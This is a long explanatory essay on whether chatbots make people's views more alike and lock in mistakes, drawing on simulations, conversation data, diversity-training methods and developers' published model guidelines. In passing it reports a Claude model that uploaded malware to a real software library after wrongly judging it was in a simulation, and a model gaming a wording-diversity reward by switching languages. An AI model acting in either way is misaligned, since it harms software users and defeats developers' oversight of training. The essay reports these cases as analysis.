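Each round trip from the users to the chatbot and back multiplies the weight of evidence by the left-hand side. If the left-hand side is 0.9, the first measurement has almost no weight left after fifty round trips, and new measurements outweigh it. If it is 1.1, the first measurement comes back with 117 times its original weight. The weight of old evidence then grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so nothing people measure later can change their minds.

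Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three settings. At 0.9, the groups' estimates converged on the truth. At 1.0, the estimates were still approaching it, but the groups were too confident. At 1.1, every group became certain of a wrong value.

(The theorem as printed is about people's private estimates, which always converge on the truth because they use only their own measurements. The proof is about the combined estimates.)

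#### How wrong does the group end up?

"Wrong" here means not exactly right, and the theorem does not specify the size of the error. The equations imply that the error can be tiny. With 100 users and a multiplier of 1.1, if only the users take measurements, the final estimate is about as accurate as an average of all their measurements over 42 rounds. That is 4,200 measurements, so the typical error is about one sixty-fifth of that of a single measurement.

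The error is larger if people trust the chatbot more. With a multiplier of 10, the first two rounds account for about nine-tenths of the weight in the final estimate. But the main danger is that the group can no longer respond to evidence. This does little harm if the truth stays the same and the early measurements were unbiased, as the model assumes. If the early measurements were biased, or if bacteria become resistant to the medicine, the group will keep believing the old answer.

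The model also assumes that people never become suspicious of the chatbot. After a thousand rounds, the average of Ann's own thousand measurements is probably very close to the truth. If she compared that average with her overall belief, she might notice a gap that her own evidence could not explain, and start to trust the chatbot less. People usually have no measurements of their own on questions about history or economics, so they could not make this comparison.

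#### Do more users make lock-in more likely?

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak. With 100 users, it holds if the chatbot and its users each give the other's claims more than a tenth of their stated weight. With 100 million users, much less trust would be enough under the same formula, which seems to imply that today's chatbots passed the threshold long ago.

That conclusion assumes that the chatbot trusts each user just as much however many there are. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Suppose the chatbot does this too, and divides a fixed amount of trust c equally among its users. Then λ₁ = c/(N − 1), and the condition for lock-in becomes

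cλ₂ > 1

Whether lock-in occurs no longer depends on the number of users. It depends on c, the number of independent people the chatbot treats all its users together as being worth. If c is 1, lock-in requires users to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves, but if c is 5, they need only trust it slightly more than a fifth as much.

Correlated errors are a reason to expect a sensible c to be small. When people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, a million people count as only about five independent people. A chatbot that weighted its users' reports correctly would therefore stop gaining confidence as more people joined. But nobody knows what c is for a real chatbot, because developers do not train models by this formula. A c of 5 and a λ₂ of 0.5 would still be well over the threshold, so this change to the model does not show that lock-in is unlikely, only that a huge number of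 users is not enough to cause it.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also built a simulation in which language models exchanged opinions in words. They took four opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue with them. One was that population decline would be great for future generations. Another was that the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

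A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, played 100 people with different views on the topic. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, and then updated their opinions. They were told that the authority was an expert, but it had learned its views from the group. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

On all four topics, the group lost most of its variety and settled near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg discussion, opinions started in two camps and were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. The pattern held across eight runs.

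The instructions probably explain a good deal of this. Under them, the authority had to choose one of the existing opinions, and the simulated people had to take an unambiguous stance and could not call the issue complex. The people also received no evidence. In one exchange, a simulated person who thought Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride heard that the judge had shown resilience and dedication, and promptly agreed. So the simulation shows that a group can reach agreement just by talking through an intermediary, but not that the group would resist correction, because nobody tried to correct it.

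### A year of real conversations

The real-world evidence in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and OpenAI's models on a free website. The conversations cover a year, with a four-month gap for GPT-4.

Qiu and colleagues used language models to list the concepts in each conversation and to pick out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with related ones on neighbouring branches, and scored how widely users' concepts were spread across it. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical.

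Qiu and colleagues first tested whether variety fell over time. Among moral, political and religious concepts, it fell for people using GPT-4 and rose for people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, variety fell for both groups. People may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but Qiu and colleagues do not think this would explain such a difference on questions of value.

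They then looked at the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the new version contributed to it. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. The result for the last GPT-3.5 update was less clear on other measures.

Finally, they followed the heaviest users individually, to check whether the bends came just from different people joining. All six versions of this test pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant, and neither of those used the main measure.

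Even the clearer results have an obvious alternative explanation, which is that people may ask a new version about different things because it is good at different things. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and call their evidence preliminary. The data also cover only which subjects people brought up, not what they believed about them. Two people who only discuss abortion with a chatbot would count as having very little variety, even if they disagreed completely about it.

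### Chatbots can also correct people

In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello and two colleagues asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

This is direct evidence that a chatbot can help people give up a mistaken belief, which would also make them more alike. It challenges the view that homogenisation always harms correction. The best reply is that the researchers chose beliefs that most experts already reject. A chatbot trained on what people have written can point out a minority's mistake, but it is less likely to point out one that nearly everyone shares. For example, a chatbot trained on the medical literature of 1846 would probably have told Semmelweis's students that bad air caused childbed fever.

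None of the studies described here tests the harder case. An experiment could give many groups the same false belief, let some of them share a chatbot that had learned it too, then supply evidence against the belief and measure how long each group took to change its mind. Qiu and colleagues leave tests that combine an AI authority with new evidence to future work. They suggest that outside researchers could start without a company's permission by running randomised experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

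### Could a mistake become permanent?

All these theories describe people who could in principle change their minds later. William MacAskill considers a more lasting danger in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that advanced AI could let one set of values dominate the world for an extremely long time.

His historical example is ancient China, where many schools of philosophy competed until emperors suppressed some and favoured others. Confucianism then dominated official thinking for most of two thousand years. But rulers died, their heirs had other ideas, and invaders sometimes replaced them. AI could remove these sources of change, because software can run indefinitely and be copied exactly. A ruler could hand power to a system that shared his values and would never be succeeded by an heir who rejected them.

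In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether it would be technically possible for an institution to keep the same goals indefinitely if it were run by AI that could do any mental work people can do. It could store a detailed record of its values in many places and repair damage to any one copy from the others. It could also keep the original AI systems in storage and restart them to check whether their successors still agreed with them. The three researchers think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

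This is a kind of error correction, but it corrects departures from the original values. If those values contain a mistake, the system will preserve it as reliably as the rest.

The argument makes the demanding assumption that whoever is in charge can build AI systems that hold the intended values, verify that they do, and defeat or persuade every rival. It does not depend on chatbots making people more alike, since a dictator could lock in his values even if most of his subjects disagreed with him. Homogenisation would matter mainly by making it easier for powerful countries to agree on what to preserve, and by leaving fewer people who wanted anything else.

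Robin Hanson doubts that anything so complicated can stay the same. He has long argued that large software systems "rot", becoming harder to adapt as people modify them, until it is cheaper to start again. He expects artificial minds to rot too, so an institution that refused to replace its old systems would fall behind its competitors. This is a good objection as long as there are competitors, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a world that no longer has any, where an inefficient institution could survive for as long as it kept working.

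Hanson also thinks that trying to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill and others have suggested that humanity might one day hold a "long reflection", putting off irreversible decisions until people have thought carefully about what they value. In a 2021 blog post, Hanson called this a "crazy bad idea". He argued that stopping everyone from acting in the meantime would take a very powerful world authority, and that the people running it might never decide that the reflection was over.

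## What could preserve variety, and at what cost?

Developers can train models to give more varied answers, governments can let different places try different policies, and users can work out their own answer before they ask a chatbot. None of these remedies requires a long reflection or a world authority. They protect different kinds of variety, and most have drawbacks.

Random variation is a poor substitute for differences that come from people's experience. Suppose a chatbot with the medical knowledge of 1846 had told half of Vienna's doctors that bad air caused childbed fever and the other half that overcrowding did. The doctors would have disagreed, but neither half would have known anything that the other didn't. A midwife who had worked in both clinics could have added evidence. Random variation becomes useful when people act on it, because a doctor who opens the windows and another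 who moves the beds apart will each learn that their remedy doesn't help. It adds only noise to a vote or a committee's decision, where nobody tries the remedies.

### Rewarding a model for being different

In one common kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. If the score measures only quality, the model may end up giving everybody its favourite answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, proposed a method called DARLING, which uses a different score:

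reward = quality × diversity

An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. A separate model, trained on people's judgements, classifies pairs of answers as the same or different in meaning.

In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two jokes differ from everything else and score 1. With some invented quality scores, the training would work like this:

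| Joke | Quality | Compared with average quality | Quality × diversity | Compared with average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bug joke | 0.9 | +0.175 | 0.6 | +0.025 |
| Second bug joke | 0.9 | +0.175 | 0.6 | +0.025 |
| Good joke about something else | 0.8 | +0.075 | 0.8 | +0.225 |
| Bad joke about something else | 0.3 | −0.425 | 0.3 | −0.275 |

Training on quality alone mainly encourages the bug jokes. DARLING most encourages the good joke about something else, and still makes the bad joke less likely. Because it multiplies the quality and diversity scores, an answer can't get a high reward just by being odd.

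Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B started at 5.3 on a test that counts how many of ten answers to a question are really different. Ordinary training reduced this to 2.1, while DARLING left it at 5.5. Quality did not fall on most tests. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the DARLING model's answers above a standard set 55% of the time, compared with 49% for the conventionally trained model. On mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, models trained with DARLING also got more right at the first attempt.

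DARLING had some drawbacks. On one set of hard prompts, the DARLING model won 31% of its comparisons and the conventional one 34%, though the margins of error overlap. Li and colleagues also print an exchange in which a user asks for the name of one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, a larger Llama model suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with several lines of reasoning despite the user's request.

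How a developer measures diversity also matters. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual wording instead of unusual meaning, the model exploited the reward on the mathematics task by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

DARLING protects the range of suggestions one model makes. This could help a society explore, because more people would hear about the second-best option and some would try it. But every suggestion still comes from the same training, so a mistake found throughout that training will also appear in the varied answers.

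### Asking for several answers

Users can get some of this variety without retraining the model. *Verbalized Sampling* (Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking, for example, for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. Preference tuning makes a model's most likely answer even more likely. When the request is for a list with probabilities, that answer is a list resembling the range the model learned from the text it was first trained on. The paper reports that in creative writing this method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly.

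This depends on what people do with the list. If everybody reads five suggestions and picks the first, their choices will be as alike as before. An app could pick one at random for each user, but then some users would get the fifth-best suggestion. In the earlier example of three acceptable answers, going back to the model's original range would cut the chance that two users get the same answer from 85% to 38%, but it would also lower the average reward from 0.96 to 0.65. Li and colleagues cite two evaluations of prompts that request variety, in which quality also often fell.

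Picking a random entry from a list is probably worth the drawbacks for jokes and pet names, but it would be reckless for drug doses.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Random variety ignores who holds which view. Research on pluralistic alignment tries to make models reflect real differences between people. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three versions:

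- An Overton pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular point of view when a user requests it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 60% of a country favours a policy, so do 60% of the model's answers.

The Overton version broadens the range of views each person reads, but it gives everybody the same list. Steering can preserve differences between groups if people ask for it. The distributional version exactly preserves the existing spread of opinion, including the proportion of people who are wrong.

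Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard tuning makes models' answers to opinion surveys less like the spread of human answers. In 2025 some of the same researchers published a training method called Spectrum Tuning to counter this. It uses more than 90 tasks in which the model must match a spread of answers or a particular person's views. They found that standard tuning had made models worse at adjusting to such examples, and that models trained with their method were often better at it than both the standard-tuned and the untuned versions.

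Even the Overton version is hard to achieve. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans whether eight models' replies to 60 questions represented their views. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means a reply covers every viewpoint people hold.

A model could raise that score by mentioning every opinion, however poor, which risks false balance. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although most climate scientists had by then accepted the first. The newspapers had preserved variety by making a fairly settled question look open. Weighting views by their support among experts avoids this, but it would have left out Semmelweis's view.

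### Teaching a model that morals change

A model can also hold a society back by preserving the values of the year it was trained. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues built tests for methods that might avoid this. They further trained a series of modern Llama models, each on text from a different century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to represent changing human values. The tests check whether a method can follow those values as they change, predict how they will change next, and cope when the AI's answers influence the people it is learning from.

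The last of these is the most relevant here because it is the feedback loop behind lock-in. But the historical models only roughly represent their periods, since even the thirteenth-century one was first trained on modern internet text. A deeper problem is that predicting how morals will change doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. Somebody extrapolating from the seventeenth century, when the Atlantic slave trade was growing, would have expected more of it. And if a method gave everybody the same prediction, it would keep values changing while making people more alike.

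### A chatbot for each person

Qiu and colleagues warn in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that personalisation, which seems an obvious remedy for sameness, may replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

Their formula suggests that the small ones could be less rigid. For a chatbot that learns from only one user, lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to be greater than 1, so at least one of the two, user or chatbot, must give the other's claims more than their full stated weight. This condition is much harder to meet than the one for a hundred users. A flattering chatbot might still meet it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it agreed with users too readily.

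Many small echo chambers would also make different mistakes, which is better than everybody making the same one if people still compare results, but they may not. A chatbot that supports whatever its user already thinks will preserve disagreement but remove Mill's reason for wanting it, which was that people would have to answer their critics. The result could be a permanent split like those in O'Connor and Weatherall's model.

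### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers publish long documents describing how their models should behave. One is *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic announced in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models. Anthropic reasons that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore wants Claude to help people weigh evidence for themselves, and to avoid encouraging excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views".

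The company also makes a version of the lock-in argument. It would rather the world entered the age of advanced AI with about today's level of diversity and balance of power than took a "less pluralistic and more centralized path", even one based on values it finds appealing now. One reason is that nobody is sure what is good in the long run. The company hopes that AI will help civilisation notice and correct its mistakes.

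Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms, and present several views where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Presenting several views only where there is no consensus guards against false balance, but it doesn't help when the consensus is mistaken. Claude is also instructed to match its confidence to the evidence, even where this conflicts with the position of official scientific bodies, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. This may help more when the consensus is wrong, but it is unclear how often a model that learned mostly from those experts' writings will have good reason to disagree.

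Anthropic also wants Claude to keep the same character and values in every conversation. This is sensible for safety because it makes Claude more predictable and harder to manipulate, but it means that millions of people consult the same character. To judge risky requests, Claude should imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. If those thousand people were asking for ordinary advice, giving them all the best single reply might be worse for the group than giving different people different good replies.

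OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instructs its models to have no agenda of their own and to help users find the truth for themselves. On contested questions, the models should describe the significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources. This protects users' access to rival opinions, but it can leave out views that no reliable source has yet taken up, and most corrections begin as views of this kind.

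#### Do the documents work?

A written instruction does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, told an audience at Harvard that he could not promise Claude would always follow the constitution. In one test, a Claude model wrongly concluded that it was on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions.

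Failures of that kind are at least visible, but homogenisation would not show up in any one conversation, since each reply could be balanced and helpful while users became more alike. To find out whether the instruction works, Anthropic or somebody else would have to track many users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use Claude.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic doesn't specify who must approve changes to the constitution. He also expects the text and discussion of it to end up in the training data of other companies' models. This could make rival chatbots more alike, even though the constitution warns against homogenisation.

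Still, having one widely used model can make mistakes quicker to correct. If Anthropic finds that Claude gives bad advice about a medicine, it can retrain the model and change the advice everywhere. From the 1840s, it took decades for advice on handwashing to reach every maternity ward. But somebody has to notice a model's bad advice first, and users who all rely on it are badly placed to do so.

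### Does Claude have a culture?

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 90 countries. He chose the questions on which countries disagree most, about subjects such as homosexuality, religion and military rule, and asked Claude each one five times.

Claude's answers were most like the average answers in Germany, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came fourteenth, at 0.77, and Libya was last, at 0.28. Claude gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions that it answered more than once.

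He then rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Adding a line saying the user was writing from Egypt, India or one of ten other countries changed how Claude framed its advice but had no detectable effect on the values behind it.

Pourdavood reports that on most questions Claude's position was more extreme than that of any country. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because he compared a single respondent with national averages. If 70% of a country's people answer 10 on a ten-point scale and the rest answer 5, the average is 8.5, and most people's answers are more extreme than that. A single Swede might well fall outside the range of national averages on many of the same questions.

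The study also cannot show whether the constitution caused the result, because the models he tested came out in 2025, before the current constitution, and he had no version of Claude trained without a constitution. Earlier studies found that OpenAI's GPT models, which were tuned differently, also gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Shared training text could explain both results.

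It is also unclear whether Claude should have changed its advice. A father in Cairo who asks a foreign chatbot about his gay son may want something other than the majority opinion in Egypt, and a model that inferred his values from where he lives would be stereotyping him. Telling GPT models to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71% to 81% of cases, so users can get some variety by asking for it.

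Even with these reservations, the study weakens the hope of avoiding a homogenisation of views. If people in Lagos, Dhaka and Stockholm take their family problems to an adviser with one set of values, the differences between their countries may shrink. One proposed remedy is to let the public write the rules, which gives more people a say but still produces one set of rules. In 2024 Saffron Huang and colleagues trained a model on a constitution written with the help of about 1,000 Americans. It showed less bias on several measures than a model trained on the company's own constitution.

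### Buying from different suppliers

Consulting several AI models instead of one helps less when they make the same mistakes, so the number of companies supplying them is a bad guide to the number of independent opinions. Kim and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.65 between the errors of models judging job applicants. At that correlation, two models count as only 1.2 independent ones, and three count as 1.3. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 would count as 1.7. A hospital that wants a second opinion should therefore test whether the second system makes different mistakes before paying for it. Governments could help by requiring companies to disclose which models they build on.

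Models trained on different text might differ more. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model whose training data is open and about 40% non-English. But different data do not guarantee different errors, and a small public model will usually be less accurate than the best commercial ones.

Somebody also has to accept the less accurate system. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring example, the two firms together did best when only one of them used the shared algorithm, but neither would volunteer to use the less accurate alternative.

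### Letting places try different policies

Local trials protect diversity of action, which training methods can't do directly. Mexico ran a good one in 1997, when it began paying poor mothers whose children went to school and had health checks. The government chose at random which of 506 villages would start first. School enrolment rose more in the villages that received payments, and the evidence helped the programme survive a change of government in 2000. The drawback was that families in the other 186 villages waited about a year and a half longer for the money.

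Trials are less informative when officials want them to succeed. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied four decades of policy experiments in China and found that more than 80% took place in areas richer than average. Local politicians also put in extra effort and money that the rest of the country could not match later. The central government did not fully allow for these advantages, so it adopted some policies that had looked good only because of where it tried them.

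Every such comparison leaves some people with the worse policy for as long as it lasts. The comparison between Vienna's two clinics was informative because women kept dying at a higher rate in one of them. Slower agreement also leaves some people with the worse policy for longer.

### Protecting people who disagree

Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. In return, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The scheme makes it safer for pilots to report things that others may not have noticed, a protection the junior doctors of Vienna lacked. It has few drawbacks beyond letting some careless pilots go unpunished.

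Instead, organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, but this seems to be less effective. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions after hearing from someone who sincerely disagreed than from someone playing devil's advocate. The laboratory study was small, but it suggests that instructing a chatbot to argue the other side will not fully replace a colleague who sincerely holds that view.

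Protection for dissenters also has to cover those who turn out to be wrong, because nobody can tell in advance which ones are right. Their colleagues then spend time answering bad objections, and some of the public will believe those objections.

### Answering before you ask

The cheapest remedy is to write down your own answer before consulting a chatbot. This protects the independence of people's errors.

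Zana Buçinca and two colleagues (2021) tested something similar with 199 people who had to make meals healthier with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its recommendation, while others had to wait for it or request it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept bad advice than designs that simply showed the recommendation with an explanation, though people still accepted some of it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most, so a company competing for users has little reason to add such a step.

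People who form their own opinion first can still take the chatbot's advice afterwards, and may do better by taking it. A hospital could record each doctor's first opinion, let her revise it after seeing the AI's, and treat the patient according to the revised opinion. From the first opinions, the hospital could learn how often the doctors and the AI make the same mistake, and whether the doctors are gradually losing the ability to disagree with it. This would take a minute or two per patient, which is enough to make people skip it in a busy hospital.
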